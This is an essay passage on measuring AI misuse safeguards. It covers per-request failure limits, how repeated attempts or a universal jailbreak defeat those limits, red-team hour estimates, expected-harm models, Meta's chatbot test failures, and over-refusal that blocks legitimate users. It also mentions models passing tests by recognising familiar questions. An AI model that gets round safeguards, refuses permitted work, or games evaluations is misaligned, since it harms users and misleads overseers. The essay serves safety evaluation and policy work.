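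The regulator also has to define the groups before seeing the results. In any system that fails at all, someone can find a group with a 100% failure rate, as the six break-ins in Anthropic's security tests show. A developer that defines the group itself might instead be tempted to choose all sensitive topics, where the system in the table passes by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

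The fourth row shows a problem with any limit per request. If each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success. How long 1,000 attempts take depends on the service. At 30 seconds each, they take about eight hours. If the company closes an account after ten suspicious requests and a new account takes two hours to set up, the same person needs 100 accounts and about five working weeks, even though r is still 0.1%.

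In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure safeguards in hours. They propose that threat experts write a representative set of harmful requests and that a paid red team try to get all of them answered. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfills over time, and adds hours for the accounts it would have closed. It then estimates how many people would give up before succeeding, and from that how much harm the model would add. Clymer and colleagues count a novice's project as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. Eight hours of retrying would hardly discourage anyone already committed to a project that long, but five extra weeks might discourage many.

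The method limits expected harm but doesn't specify the threshold. It is still conditional, because it excludes harmless queries and its request set has to represent what attackers want.

They also recommend that the red team keep working after release and that the developer be able to fix problems within a set period (one month in their example). A test before release can't cover a universal jailbreak, a trick that turns any blocked question into one that the model answers. If one spread online and 5% of harmful requests in the running example used it, the system would fail at least 500 times a day, fifty times the limit, even though it had passed all 3,000 tests.

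### Counting harm as well as failures

The problem in the last row of the table is severity. A single r limit for all harmful requests counts help with a petty fraud the same as help with a nerve agent. According to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of safety benchmarks have the same defect, because they reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how severe each failure is.

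Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that limits on misuse should apply to expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all kinds of attack. The chance of success here is the chance that a real attack works, and getting a harmful answer is only one step towards that. An attack usually has several phases, and all of them must succeed. If each of five phases succeeds half the time, the attack works about 3% of the time. If AI made one phase certain to succeed, that would rise to about 6%.

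Suppose the developer has reduced r to 0.1% for the 50 requests a day about weapons of mass destruction. The system then gives about 18 harmful answers a year. If one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to an attack that kills 50 people, the expected toll is 0.09 deaths a year. If one in 100 does, it is nine deaths a year. Whether a given limit on r is strict or reckless therefore depends on how often harmful answers lead to attacks, which nobody has measured.

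Anterola and colleagues base their cybersecurity model on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe the model's values as illustrative, and they conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin for any numerical limit. I think expected harm is the right quantity in principle, but a developer can't yet measure it, while it can measure r in an afternoon. One practical compromise is to sort requests into a few classes by rough estimates of severity and set a lower limit on r for each more severe class.

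### Whether software can have a failure rate

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to borrowing numbers from hardware safety at all. Hardware parts wear out and break at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic: a definite cause produces them every time it occurs, until someone changes the design. The standard makes the same distinction, with numerical targets for hardware and qualitative requirements for systematic failures, as *Concepts and Requirements* explains. Software developers reach a SIL mainly by following stricter methods, such as formal verification, and Khlaaf points out that many of these methods don't work on machine learning models, whose design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

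The objection is partly right. A developer that finds a failing question and trains the model to refuse it has removed one cause, and a clean retest on the same questions gives no evidence about the other causes. But a defined group of questions has a meaningful failure rate even if the causes aren't random, and models also choose their words partly at random. A bigger problem is that attackers change the group. An r limit describes the requests people send now, so it needs to be tested regularly with new questions.

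Khlaaf's proposal is close to choosing a conditioning set. Engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly, such as highways in clear weather. Khlaaf wants developers to do the same for AI systems and to assess risks separately for each use. A car that is safe on a clear highway may not be safe on city streets, and an average over both would mostly reflect whichever it drives on more.

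### Meta's unreleased chatbot

In one case where a company's conditional failure rates became public, they were so high that the exact limit didn't matter. They emerged in a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation and other harms through its design choices and deceptive statements. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that a chatbot failed 66.8% of Meta's internal tests on child sexual exploitation. Meta did not release the chatbot. The state later won a $942 million judgment in the case as a whole, according to its briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta*.

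If one message in 100,000 had involved child sexual exploitation, and the chatbot had failed on nothing else, its average failure rate p would have been one in 150,000, which looks harmless.

If 66.8% is a simple share of tests, Meta must have run at least 184 of them, because no smaller number gives that percentage. The 95% interval for 184 tests is about 60% to 74%. The test requests may have been harder than real requests from children and predators, so we can't use the figure to predict how often the chatbot would have failed in use. But even if the failure rate on real requests were a hundred times lower, it would still be nearly seven times the 0.1% limit.

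Showing that a system breaks a limit takes far fewer tests than showing that it meets one. If r were 0.1%, the first ten tests would produce two or more failures only about once in 22,000 tries. Ten tests could therefore have been enough to reject this chatbot, while accepting a good one takes at least 3,000.

### Refusing too much

A model that refused everything would meet any limit on harmful answers. Anthropic addressed this problem in advice on safety tests published on November 13, 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test of refusals while leaving someone in crisis without help, which Anthropic counts as a failure.

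Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other, and there is so much harmless traffic that blocking even a small share of it affects many people. Suppose a new filter lowers r from 1% to 0.1% in the running example, which prevents 90 harmful answers a day. If it also blocks 0.1% of harmless queries, it blocks about 1 million of them a day, or 11,000 for each harmful answer it prevents. That may be worth it for requests about weapons of mass destruction but not for requests for insults.

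Dilution can hide false refusals too. The 1 million refusals would not be spread evenly across harmless queries. If they all fell on the 10 million queries about sensitive topics, the filter would block one in ten of those queries, including many from nurses, biologists and security staff. The developer could still truthfully report a false refusal rate of 0.1%. A useful false refusal rate would cover only legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones.

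Anthropic treats a whole simulated conversation as one trial and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A limit of 0.1% per reply would permit a failure in about 2% of conversations with 20 independent replies, so a regulator has to specify whether the limit applies to replies, conversations or people.

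Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a grant program on users' wellbeing, gives more detailed guidance. It asks researchers to include cases of different severity and report each level separately. As rough minimums for research, it suggests 1,000 different items for single-question tests and 100 for long conversations. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,000 items would put r below 0.3%, and no failures in 100 would put it below 3%, so neither would show that a model meets a 0.1% limit. If the researcher divides the items evenly among three severity levels, the upper bound for each level is three times higher.

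### Laws and company rules

The main laws and company rules on severe AI risk do not set their limits as a failure rate per request. Anterola and colleagues compare several of them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks if it gives enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic removed its cybersecurity category in February 2026.

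The rules on safeguards are also qualitative. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), before release, a model that reaches the High capability level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A limit on r could fit into a safety case, but OpenAI would have to choose the limit and the group of requests it covers.

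Companies have a reasonable argument for avoiding a number, since a developer given a fixed figure may aim only to pass the test. But a word like "sufficiently" makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken its rule. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on private tests, so third parties can't verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A limit on r would be much easier to audit than a limit on p. An outside auditor could send 3,000 harmful requests if the company agreed not to close the auditor's accounts, while checking p would require the company's private traffic. The auditor would need new requests for each test, because a model can score well by recognizing questions from its training data, as Anthropic warned in its November advice. The auditor could publish the definition of the group and the pass rule before the test, and the questions only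 afterward.
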